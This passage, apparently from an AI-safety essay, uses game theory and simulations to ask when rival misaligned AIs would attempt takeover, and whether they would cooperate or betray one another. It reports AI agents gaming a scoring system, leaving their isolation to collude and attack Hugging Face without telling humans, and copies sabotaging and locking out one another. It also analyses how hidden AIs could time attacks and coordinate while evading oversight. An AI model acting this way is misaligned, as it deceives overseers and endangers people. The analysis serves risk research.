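A large lead also lasts only until the follower completes its defence, so the leader has to use it before then. It could do so without openly attacking humanity, by corrupting a competitor's training run or destroying its model weights, and people might blame ordinary hackers or a technical fault. With its rival gone, the leader could go back to waiting as a lone schemer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say their model suits fights between AIs better than fights between AIs and people, because defeating humanity would probably resemble a conventional war more than a computer attack. Fear of a rival could therefore lead to early sabotage without a premature takeover attempt, and people would learn much less from the sabotage than from a takeover attempt.

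### Attacking or building a defence

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's fuller model, a leader that can eliminate its rival compares the expected value of attacking with the value of leaving the other AI alone. Suppose the leader values victory at 100 and peaceful coexistence at 50, and has a 92 percent chance of winning. It should attack unless failure is worth less than −525, a loss more than five times as large as the prize. This is why they expect a confident leader to attack almost always, unless the penalty for failure is severe.

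More rivals make the attack less attractive in this model, because the leader has to defeat every one of them to gain sole control. If the leader has a 92 percent chance of beating each of 19 rivals, and the outcomes are independent, it has only about a 21 percent chance of beating them all. The chance is probably lower in practice, since the leader would have to divide its resources among 19 targets. Each AI also faces more potential attackers, which gives it another reason to spend effort on defence.

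With the twenty AIs, by contrast, extra rivals made attacking more attractive, because each AI loses everything if another one wins, however carefully it has prepared. The AIs in the lag-attack-defence model can make themselves safe from another AI's takeover, and a safe AI has much less reason to hurry. Whether rivalry leads to early attacks on humanity therefore depends heavily on whether a hidden AI can defend itself against its rivals.

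Protecting itself from rivals looks difficult for a schemer inside a company's data centre. It could copy itself to secret servers, which would protect it from its developers as well as from a rival, but people might notice. It could instead do its ordinary security work very well, which would make it harder for rivals to take over but would also make its own takeover harder later. A schemer that cared only about winning might accept this for a while if it was well behind the leader, but probably not if it was ahead.

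### What an AI knows about its rivals

A model that had never heard of other AIs would behave like a lone schemer. This is probably not true of current models, because they learn about other AI companies from their training data. They are more likely to be unsure whether those companies' models are misaligned and ready to attack. Such a vague suspicion would bring an attack forward only slightly. Suppose the schemer with the 2 percent monthly risk thought there was a one in ten chance that such rivals existed, and that they would add 8 percentage points to its risk if they did. It would then add roughly 0.8 points to its estimate of the risk, and would attack once its chance of success reached about 86 percent instead of 90.

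An AI may also not know whether its rivals have already tried and failed. *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize* (Alpern and Howard, 2017) analyses a similar problem, in which equally skilled marksmen walk towards their targets with one silent shot each. They become more accurate as they approach, and the one who hits from the greatest distance wins. Nobody knows whether the others have fired. If we read distance as time, this resembles AIs whose plans improve while they wait and whose failed attempts stay secret. The table uses the paper's formula for the case in which nobody gets a prize if everyone misses. The last column gives the result when all the AIs can see each other's failures.

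| Number of AIs | Earliest secret attempt comes at a success chance of | Average success chance of secret attempts | First visible attempt comes at a success chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 18% | 35% | 20% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 15% | 5% |

To derive the last column, suppose that one of *n* AIs attacks with a success chance of *p*, and that if it fails, the remaining *n* − 1 AIs each have an equal chance of winning later. Attacking gives an AI a *p* chance of winning, while letting another AI attack first at the same moment gives it a chance of (1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1). These are equal when *p* is 1/*n*. Each visible failure reduces *n*, so the remaining AIs can wait a little longer. The last AI, with no rivals left, can wait until it is certain to succeed.

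Keeping failures secret has little effect on when the first attempts come. The number of competitors matters far more, and with twenty AIs the first attempts come very early whether or not failures are secret. The duel exaggerates the danger of waiting in one respect, because the marksmen can't shoot at or hide from each other. It also leaves out anything people do after a miss.

An AI may also be unsure whether it leads or lags. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If professional evaluators have trouble, an AI may also struggle to know its own rank. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this uncertainty favours defence. An AI that may be behind is less likely to win if it attacks, and more likely to be attacked soon by a stronger rival. Companies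 that keep their models' abilities secret might therefore make an early war between AIs less likely.

A rival can make an AI attack before it has properly tested its plan. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models two players who can each take a risky action immediately or first spend resources to find out whether it is a good idea. A player alone would investigate until it was confident enough to act. With a competitor, players who start out fairly optimistic investigate less and more often take the risk immediately. An AI in that position might skip tests that would have revealed a fatal flaw in its plan, because a rival could win while it was running them. Its attack would then be more likely to fail than its preparation time alone would suggest, which supports the argument that rivalry helps humanity by provoking early attacks that fail.

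### Goals that leave room for others

So far we have assumed that an AI loses everything if a rival wins. That may be nearly true of an AI that wants to fill the universe with one particular object, since it would count any other use of matter as a loss. An AI with limited wants, the kind that might accept a deal with people, could also be content to share the world with other AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest that developers build systems whose goals have an upper limit, so that they would gain little more from sole control.

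Suppose an AI values sole control at 1, a shared world at 0.9 and defeat at 0. If no rival threatens it, it should attack only when its chance of success is above 90 percent. But if a rival may seize everything with probability *q* while it waits, then waiting is worth only 0.9 × (1 − *q*). Once *q* exceeds about 78 percent, even an attack with a 20 percent chance of success is better than waiting. Modest goals make an AI much more patient, but they don't protect it from a rival that wants everything. If only a few of twenty AIs are that ambitious, the modest ones may still attack because they expect others to.

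A rival's ambitions are also hard to verify. Any AI would gain by appearing modest if this kept the others from attacking, so a truthful claim to want very little would sound the same as a false one. Developers could help by making the limits on an AI's goals visible to outsiders, but if they could check its goals that well, they could probably have discovered that it was misaligned.

### A parallel among AI developers

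The companies and states that build AI can face similar pressure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers racing to deploy a powerful AI that may turn out to be misaligned and cause a global disaster. Whoever deploys first gets most of the prize, but the disaster harms both equally. A developer that expects the other to deploy anyway can't avoid the disaster by holding back, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. Suppose that deployment costs 1 unit, the AI has an even chance of being safe, a disaster would do 100 units of harm to each side, and the first to deploy gets the whole prize. Each developer then prefers going first to coming second if the prize is worth more than 2 units. A developer that could prevent the disaster by not deploying would want a prize of at least 102.

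Tan's result, which is about players that are not AIs, applies only partly to AIs. A failed takeover attempt mainly harms the AI that made it, so the fear of failure remains a deterrent. But people might respond to any failed attempt by shutting down every advanced AI. If an AI is sure that some rival will attack and fail, it expects to lose its opportunity in that shutdown whether it attacks or not, so the threat of a shutdown gives it no reason to hold back. If it has only one or two cautious rivals, its own restraint might be enough to prevent the shutdown, and the threat could still deter it.

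## Why the most overconfident AI attacks first

An AI can also attack too early by mistake. If many misaligned AIs each estimate how long they need to prepare, some will guess too low, and the one with the lowest guess will attack first. This can happen even if no AI fears another. In a post, titotal explored this with several simulations, but called them illustrative and warned readers not to treat them as predictions.

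### titotal's simulations

In the simplest simulation, 1,000 hidden AIs each need ten years of preparation to reach a good chance of victory, say 80 percent. None of them knows this, so each has to guess. Their guesses follow a normal distribution with an average of ten years and a standard deviation of two, so about two thirds fall between eight and twelve. Each AI attacks once its guessed time has passed. Over many runs, the first attack comes most often at about 3.8 years, and never near ten, because its date depends only on the lowest guess.

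With ten AIs, the first attack usually comes at about 7.5 years, and the attacker is still almost never ready. With three, titotal thinks the first attacker has a decent chance of being ready and an equal chance of being at least four years early. An exact calculation puts these chances at 12.5 percent and 7 percent, respectively. In the remaining cases, about four out of five, the first attacker is less than four years early.

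In another simulation, the AIs arrive one after another over five years. The preparation they need falls from ten years for the earliest models to one year for the latest, and the standard deviation of their guesses falls from three years to one. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker was 7.6 years too early. The weakest forecasters arrived first, and the better AIs arrived too late to act before them.

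titotal also found a case in which a well-prepared AI strikes first. The releases are spread over 50 years, the preparation needed falls from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation falls from ten years to a tenth of a year. If these declines are steady, the last model attacks in year 51. The first model would have to underestimate its task by 49 years, almost five standard deviations, to attack before that. When titotal cut the initial requirement to 70 years, the first attack was premature again, because an error of two standard deviations was then enough. A competent AI therefore gets to strike first if early models see takeover as very distant and later models improve quickly.

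### Why the earliest guess is so far off

The first attack comes after a given date only if every AI's guess is later than that date. One AI has a 97.7 percent chance of guessing more than six years. The chance that three independent AIs all guess more than six years is 0.977³, or about 93 percent. For 1,000 independent AIs, it is about one in ten billion.

Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, calculates that the largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, with a 95 percent range of 2.68 to 4.05. The smallest draw lies equally far below the mean, so if attack dates average ten years with a standard deviation of two, the first attack comes at 3.5 years on average and usually between 1.9 and 4.6. The most common date, titotal's 3.8 years, is slightly later because a few very early attacks pull the average down. *Calculating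 The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.54 standard deviations for ten draws, which puts the average first attack at 6.9 years, and 0.85 for three draws, which puts it at 8.3 years.

The risk to people depends on the attacker's chance of success when it attacks. Suppose each AI's odds of success double every year and reach 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance, in year ten. With 1,000 AIs, the first attack would come at 3.5 years and have about a 4 percent chance of success. An attack at 6.9 years would have a 32 percent chance. With three AIs, the first attack would come at 8.3 years and have a 55 percent chance.

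### When the AIs make the same mistakes

titotal's simulations draw each guess independently. Real AIs may make similar mistakes, for instance because they learned from much of the same data. Each error then has a part that all the AIs share and a part of its own, and only the second part separates the first attacker from the rest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the individual part has a standard deviation of 2 × √0.1, or about 0.63 years.

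*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to derive results for equally correlated draws from those for independent ones. The gap between the average date of the first attack and year ten is √(1 − *ρ*) times the gap for independent draws, where *ρ* is the correlation. The table gives this average date, with the attacker's chance of success at that time in brackets.

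| Number of AIs | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.77 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 years (55%) | 9.2 years (70%) | 9.5 years (73%) |
| 10 | 6.9 years (32%) | 8.5 years (59%) | 9.0 years (67%) |
| 100 | 5.0 years (11%) | 7.6 years (43%) | 8.4 years (57%) |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years (4%) | 6.9 years (32%) | 7.9 years (49%) |

With 1,000 AIs and a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, the average first attack moves from 3.5 years to about eight, and its chance of success rises from 4 percent to about even. The timing also varies a lot, because the shared error can move every AI's date by years. In about one case in seven, all the AIs are so pessimistic that even the first attacker waits until it is ready. If they are all optimistic, the attacks come early. Either way, half of the AIs have attacked within about two years of the first attack, compared with six and a half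 years when the errors are independent. People therefore have less time to use what they learn from the first failure.

The 0.77 column is based on *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the already-known answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of this similarity arises because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but a takeover attempt could hold similar surprises, such as a human defence that none of the AIs had anticipated. At a correlation of 0.77, the first of 1,000 AIs attacks no earlier than the first of ten independent ones.

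Spiro's models are old, and newer ones may be even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models in one dataset and 71 in another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in the first dataset and 60 percent in the second, at least about double the rate expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. In a much smaller test of 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, though with so few questions, some of the overlap could be chance.

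The table's top row is the most realistic because only a handful of companies are likely to produce serious rivals. With three AIs and a correlation of 0.77, the first attack comes less than a year early and has a 70 percent chance of success, compared with 80 percent for a lone AI that judges its readiness correctly. Differences in optimism would do little to protect people in that case. They would help much more if there were hundreds of capable AIs that had learned to plan in very different ways.

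### How well models judge their own abilities

The simulations assume that the guesses are right on average, but models tested in 2025 and 2026 were too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and had another copy of each model estimate whether the finished work was correct.

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimated success rate |
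|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

If an AI overestimated its odds of takeover by the same factor, it would believe it had an 80 percent chance when its true chance was 25 to 49 percent. If its odds doubled every year, it would attack two to three and a half years too early. This estimate is rough because fixing software differs greatly from defeating humanity.

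A lone schemer with the same bias would also attack too early, so overconfidence that all the AIs share is no reason to prefer rivals. The first attack by any of several rivals comes earlier than a lone AI's only if the rivals' errors differ. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models whose errors differed little. Before starting work, all three predicted the same result on 87 percent of tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

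An AI able to take over the world might still misjudge its chances. So far, greater ability hasn't reliably brought more accurate self-assessment. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its success on programming tasks. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they could do, although Claude models improved from one generation to the next. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of tasks tested. But companies have since released stronger models, and they have good reason to train for accurate self-assessment because it makes agents more useful.

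Some models also learn from failure. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, a model received nine job offers in a row, earning a dollar for each job it completed and losing a dollar for each one it failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only about half, while GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many as before. All the models chose sensibly given their estimates of how likely they were to succeed, so their losses came from errors in those estimates. A hidden AI might likewise become more careful after seeing another one fail.

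Takeover is harder to practise than programming. titotal points out that an AI would have to predict how people all over the world would respond, and that it could learn some of what it needs to know only through experiments that might expose it. If AIs became good at this kind of forecasting, the effect would mostly vanish. With a standard deviation of 0.2 years instead of two, even the first of 1,000 independent AIs to attack would wait 9.4 years on average and have a 72 percent chance of success.

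Good security could also prevent the early failed attacks. If companies reliably stop weak AIs from trying, the first AI to get past their security may be strong enough to win. But a company that catches an AI preparing an attack learns much of what it would have learned from a failed one, as long as it recognizes that the AI was preparing an attack.

### Whether an AI would correct for its own optimism

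Auction bidders face a similar problem, called the winner's curse. When several oil companies bid for a field of unknown value, the one that overestimates it most tends to win and pay too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a related problem among agents who all want the same outcome and can each bring about a change alone. Suppose the change would do harm equal to one standard deviation of the agents' errors in estimating its value. If each agent acts on its own estimate, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent with four agents.

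A careful bidder avoids the winner's curse by bidding less than its own estimate, and an AI could similarly wait past its planned date. If that date arrives and no other AI has attacked, it can infer that it may be the most optimistic of the group. If it knew it was one of 1,000 AIs whose errors were independent and had a standard deviation of two years, it would have reason to wait about six and a half years longer.

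*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* calculates how much such reasoning helps. In one example, 15 agents each receive a private signal about whether an action is good, and each signal is right 75 percent of the time. If every agent simply follows its signal, a harmful action goes ahead almost 99 percent of the time. Rational agents know that their choice matters only if everyone else holds back, which suggests that the others received unfavourable signals. Each therefore acts on a favourable signal only about 15 percent of the time. By the post's formulas, the harmful action still goes ahead about 43 percent of the time.

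The agents in that example lose nothing when another succeeds, but an AI with rivals could lose everything by waiting. It also has to guess how many other schemers exist and whether any have already failed in secret. Fear of rivals therefore makes overconfidence harder to correct.

AIs with a common goal could compare estimates if they could communicate safely. One that expected to be ready in 3.5 years might learn that three equally good forecasters had each guessed ten, making the average of the four estimates 8.4 years. Rivals have less reason to believe one another, since each might gain by persuading the others to wait. Conflicting goals matter here mainly because they make it harder for AIs to correct their estimates this way. The early first attack requires only many AIs that judge for themselves, even if they share a goal.

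### Very cautious AIs and very weak ones

An AI that knows its forecasts are unreliable might wait until it feels almost certain of victory. If the odds double every year, reaching a 99 percent chance takes 4.6 years longer than reaching 80 percent. If all 1,000 independent AIs waited for 99 percent and made errors of the same size as before, the first attack would come at 8.1 years on average and have a 53 percent chance of success, whereas it would be nearly hopeless if they waited only for 80 percent.

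But every AI would have to be this cautious. One willing to accept a 10 percent chance of winning would attack after 4.8 years, even if it judged its odds perfectly. titotal imagines an AI that values victory so highly that it would attack with a one-in-a-million chance, but doubts such extreme AIs will exist. The models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments were generally risk-averse, but they were playing for a dollar at a time.

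The most overconfident AI may also be bad at attacking. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and found that weak models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated themselves more than GPT-4o did. The pattern was less pronounced when models had to write code. If weaker AIs also overestimate their ability to take over more than stronger ones do, the first attacks would be even more likely to fail than their timing suggests, but we would learn less from them about what a competent AI could do.

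But the first attacker need not be the weakest AI. Figures in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* imply that the most overconfident of 100 AIs would have an even chance of also being the weakest only if overconfidence and weakness had a correlation of about 0.91. With a correlation of 0.5, the first attacker among 1,000 would on average be weaker than about 89 percent of the others. People might laugh at its attack and relax. titotal thinks this would be a problem only if there were few rogue AIs, because a series of increasingly strong attacks would be hard to ignore. With three similar AIs, the second attack might already be competent.

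## Whether misaligned AIs would stay rivals

Both arguments assume that several misaligned AIs would compete. If they cooperated instead, none would have to attack early, and people might face one well-prepared attempt rather than many poor ones. AIs with conflicting goals have a reason to cooperate, because people are an obstacle to all of them. But each might gain even more by turning on its partners.

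### A payoff table for two AIs

Suppose two hidden AIs can each attack now or wait and grow stronger. If both wait, they are sure to defeat humanity, and then they fight each other with equal chances of winning. An AI that attacks first gains an advantage, for instance by seizing the other's computers, but gives up further preparation. The table shows each AI's percentage chance of ending up in control, with the first AI's chance listed first.

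| | Second AI attacks | Second AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| First AI attacks | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| First AI waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

The first AI does better by attacking, whatever the second does. Attacking gives it a 20 percent chance of taking control instead of 10 if the second AI attacks, and 51 percent instead of 50 if the second waits. The second AI faces the same choice, so both attack, and each has a 20 percent chance when it could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. People are better off when both AIs attack, because they then keep control in 60 percent of cases, whereas they are certain to lose it if both wait.

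The dilemma depends on attacking first being worth 51, one point more than the 50 each AI gets if both wait. If attacking first were worth 49, an AI that expected the other to wait would do best to wait too, and joint waiting would be stable. Waiting would still take a lot of trust, because an AI that waits while the other attacks gets 10 instead of the 20 it would get by attacking too. It would do better by waiting only if it were more than about 91 percent sure that the other would also wait. That threshold would fall to about 33 percent if attacking first were worth 30.

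Nobody knows which number is realistic. AIs that have already built defences against one another have less to fear from a surprise attack, so they should find it easier to wait together.

### Dividing the world in advance

AIs could also agree beforehand on how to divide what they win. If one AI wants red paperclips and another wants blue ones, they could split the available metal, or they could merge their goals and both make purple paperclips. Dividing resources is probably easier than merging goals, because a trained AI may have no precise formula for its goals that could be combined with another AI's.

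The stronger AI would expect a larger share. If it would win a fight 70 percent of the time, and the fight would destroy a tenth of the prize, then fighting would get the stronger AI 63 percent of the prize on average and the weaker one 27 percent. Both would therefore gain from any agreement that gives the stronger AI between 63 and 73 percent.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used this kind of reasoning to ask why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. His main answers were that each side has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it, and that neither side can commit itself to keeping an agreement. He found a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, less convincing.

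Private information can prevent a deal if both sides are too optimistic. Hidden AIs would have to be very optimistic, because fighting each other gives humanity a good chance of defeating both. In the payoff table, each AI has a 20 percent chance of winning if both attack. For no division to satisfy both, their estimates would have to add up to more than 100 percent, so on average each would have to overestimate its chance by a factor of more than 2.5. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested overestimated their success at programming by factors of about 2.1 to 3.5, so an error that large is possible.

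The difficulty of committing to an agreement is probably a bigger obstacle. An AI will keep an agreement only if its share exceeds what it would get from a surprise attack. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 points. If each could get 51 by attacking first, no split would hold, because their shares would have to total at least 102. If each could get only 49, an even split could work. Unequal AIs can also reach a stable agreement. If a surprise attack would get the stronger AI 60 and the weaker one 35, an even split would fail, but a split of 62 to 38 would give neither a reason to attack.

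An agreement between two AIs that is stable today can break down if one improves faster than the other. Suppose they have agreed on an even split, and each would expect to get 49 percent by launching a surprise attack. One is improving faster and by next year will be strong enough to demand 70 percent. Nothing can hold it to a promise not to reopen the agreement, so the other would rather attack now than wait and end up with 30 percent. New releases can change which company has the best model within weeks, so AIs would often have reason to fear such a shift in power.

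Indivisible prizes are less important, because most goals need matter and energy, which AIs can divide. But some goals rule out certain methods of takeover. For example, an AI that wants to keep people alive in drugged contentment can't accept a plan that kills everyone. It might persuade its partner to spare some people, or it might pretend to agree and betray its partner at the last moment.

### Whether AIs could trust a promise

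Hidden AIs have no court to enforce agreements between them, and any third AI strong enough to punish cheating would be a competitor with a reason to eliminate both sides.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AIs could keep agreements without an enforcer. He thought that once AIs can reason about each other's code, playing them off against one another stops working, and the whole group can probably behave like a single agent. He argued that people couldn't join such agreements because they can't reliably reason about a superhuman AI's code.

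The argument relies on the fact that an AI, unlike a person, could let its partner check whether a promise is sincere by giving the partner a copy of itself. The partner could study the copy, or put it in situations where it would gain from betrayal and watch what it does. If each AI cooperated only with partners that passed this test, an AI that planned to cheat would get no agreement.

AIs that tried to establish trust by letting each other inspect and test copies of themselves would face several practical problems. A current model consists of billions of numbers or more, and researchers understand only part of what they do. A copy might recognise the test and behave well, just as a schemer does when its developers test it. The partner could also search the copy for weaknesses to attack, and an AI inside a company's data centre would find it hard to send a copy to a rival unnoticed. AIs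 may eventually solve these problems, but perhaps only after they become able to attempt a takeover. In the period between, they would be dangerous to people but still unable to trust one another, so the argument from early failure would apply.

Until then, an AI would have to judge its partners by what they say and do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a model made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful model could notice contradictions. As the liar lied more often, Anthropic's Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the company's Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. Models that are easy to deceive may join alliances readily, but their partners could also easily betray them.

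Two AIs might instead build a new AI that serves both and give it the power to enforce their agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggests that developers could agree to build a joint system to prevent bargaining failures between their AIs. Misaligned AIs could do the same if they could reliably give the new AI the goals they had agreed on. Their own developers failed to give them the intended goals, and the AIs would have to do this work in secret.

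### Whether the AIs will be much alike

Advanced AIs may also closely resemble one another, which would make them more likely to cooperate. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing model instead of training their own. A competitor training its own model will probably follow the method that has already worked, because a failed attempt would be very expensive. Developers also use existing models to help build new ones, and this can pass on the same flaws. By the time smaller groups can afford to try riskier methods, their models will be far behind the leading ones.

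If this is right, the leading AIs will probably all be misaligned or all be trustworthy. Misaligned AIs with similar goals could wait for the best moment and attack together, so no premature attack would warn people. An AI facing replacement would also have less reason to act early, because its successor would probably pursue much the same goal.

But similar AIs don't necessarily share goals. Humans are similar and still go to war, and copies of one model can be rivals too. Developers who use the same method are aiming for the same goal, but they don't choose the unintended goals that misaligned AIs end up with, so small differences in training data might produce different ones. AIs' ability to coordinate may also develop gradually, in which case people might see clumsy joint attempts before a competent one.

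Similarity makes other AIs easier to predict, since an AI can ask what it would do in their place. But the answer may be that it would betray them. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

In a pricing game, three to eight agents acted as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Collusion may have been so easy because a seller that undercut the others could expect them to respond in the next round. That deterrent would be missing if one AI could destroy its rival in a surprise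 attack.

### Informing on a rival and stopping the leader

A member of an alliance can also betray its partner by reporting it to people, which removes a competitor and may make people trust the informer more. Suppose full control is worth 100 to an AI, and it has an even share, worth 50, of an alliance that is certain to win. If it informs on its partner and escapes suspicion, it becomes a lone schemer with a 70 percent chance of takeover. If its partner exposes it in return, it gets nothing. Informing is then the better choice for the AI if the chance of being exposed is below about 29 percent.

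Partners that hold evidence against each other therefore have a reason to stay loyal. An AI that has learned of a rival's plans without revealing its own has much less to fear from reporting them. Developers could reward informing, for example through the deals that Redwood Research proposes. They could also monitor agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family, as the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends. Even if that monitor were misaligned too, it might gain by reporting what it saw.

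Larger alliances are more likely to be exposed. If each member independently has a 5 percent chance per year of informing on the others, a pair has about a 10 percent chance of being exposed within a year, and a group of twenty has a 64 percent chance. Only a few companies' models could be serious rivals, so an alliance among them would be easier to keep secret than one among many models.

AIs outside an alliance also have a reason to help people against whichever AI is closest to winning, because its victory would end their chances. Once people had stopped that AI, the others would turn on the next leader. People might survive several takeover attempts this way, although the AIs would probably resist any measure that threatened all of them, such as switching off the electricity grid. This protection works only if the other AIs notice an attempt in time. An AI that repeatedly helped people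 might also earn enough trust and access to make a better attempt of its own.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unplanned cooperation among AI agents began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

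The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of them from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

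The agents attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI would score their work. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted access to the scoring system or information about it, and 21 said they wanted to help other agents or strengthen the group. An agent could have several motives. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI to sort these motives and didn't have time to check the results in detail.

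The agents often helped one another even when this didn't advance their own tasks. They shared discoveries, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own work but might teach the others something useful. One promised to run such an experiment, tried to delay it by two hours, and then apparently agreed to go ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise.

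The volunteers often gave up little by helping. Several, including the agent that had tried to delay, believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing, and recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets. Another agent prepared an experiment but deleted it minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its own task too great.

The agents also organised themselves by assigning work, asking others to hold off on certain actions, and giving one another the right to veto risky steps. These rules sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures.

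Within days, and without instructions from people, the agents built the kind of tools that hidden AIs would need in order to cooperate. Between three and six agents considered telling humans what was happening, but none did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it.

But the agents' tasks did not conflict. One agent's success took nothing from the others, and a trick that fooled the scoring system would have helped them all. The incident is therefore strong evidence that AIs with compatible aims can organise themselves, but much weaker evidence that rivals would.

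Training may explain some of this cooperation. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction is an important reason they were willing to defer to the group. Other training can have the opposite effect. In a simulated business competition, Anthropic's Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals after training that included resistance to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out the relevant training for Claude Opus 4.8. Whether AIs cooperate may therefore depend as much on habits learned in training as on long-term interests.

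### Agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which agents did have conflicting aims. Three copies of one model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and at first none knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour trials for each model.

Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of the system, wrote software that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised their own programs as someone else's. Some runs ended when one copy took control by force, and others ended when all but one gave up. In the rest, the copies either agreed on a truce or never settled the conflict.

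Outcomes varied greatly between models. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. But greater ability didn't simply make the agents more peaceful, since copies of Anthropic's Mythos models often locked the others out first. In some runs they later undid the lockout and agreed to a truce.

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to settle their conflict with a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest program. Although the copy that favoured Rust had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably help it win, the losers accepted the result and gave up their own assignments without anyone forcing them to.

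A truce between hidden schemers would be harder to reach. The agents in the experiment could openly ask a person to settle their conflict, and in many of the successful runs they did ask for human help. Schemers that asked people to mediate would reveal themselves. A misaligned AI might also have to give up most of what it wants, whereas an agent that loses a contest over programming languages gives up only an assignment. The 98 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often schemers would make peace.

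### What copies of one model can show

About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one OpenAI research model, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's experiment, all three agents in each run were copies of the same model.

Copies of the same AI sabotaged one another when given different instructions, so a common origin doesn't prevent conflict. Copies can also show that AIs are able to organise without a human plan, but they are much weaker evidence of whether AIs from different developers would trust one another. Wijk and colleagues saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the sender and reader were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. AIs with different training might misunderstand each other more often and find it harder to predict when a partner would cheat.

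The cooperation between the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol is only slightly better evidence, because OpenAI developed both. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also used public code repositories to coordinate during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Unplanned coordination is therefore not limited to one company's models, but these were again copies of one model. Spiro found that forecasting errors were highly correlated across models from three companies, though this concerns the models' judgement and not their goals.

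A better test would use models from several companies, give them lasting goals that conflict, and let them gain from secretly betraying one another. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in their behavior than those in its experiments, partly because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. That variety would make a simultaneous attack by every misaligned AI less likely than the experiments with copies might suggest, but a few AIs could still form an alliance.

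### When an alliance becomes a patient schemer

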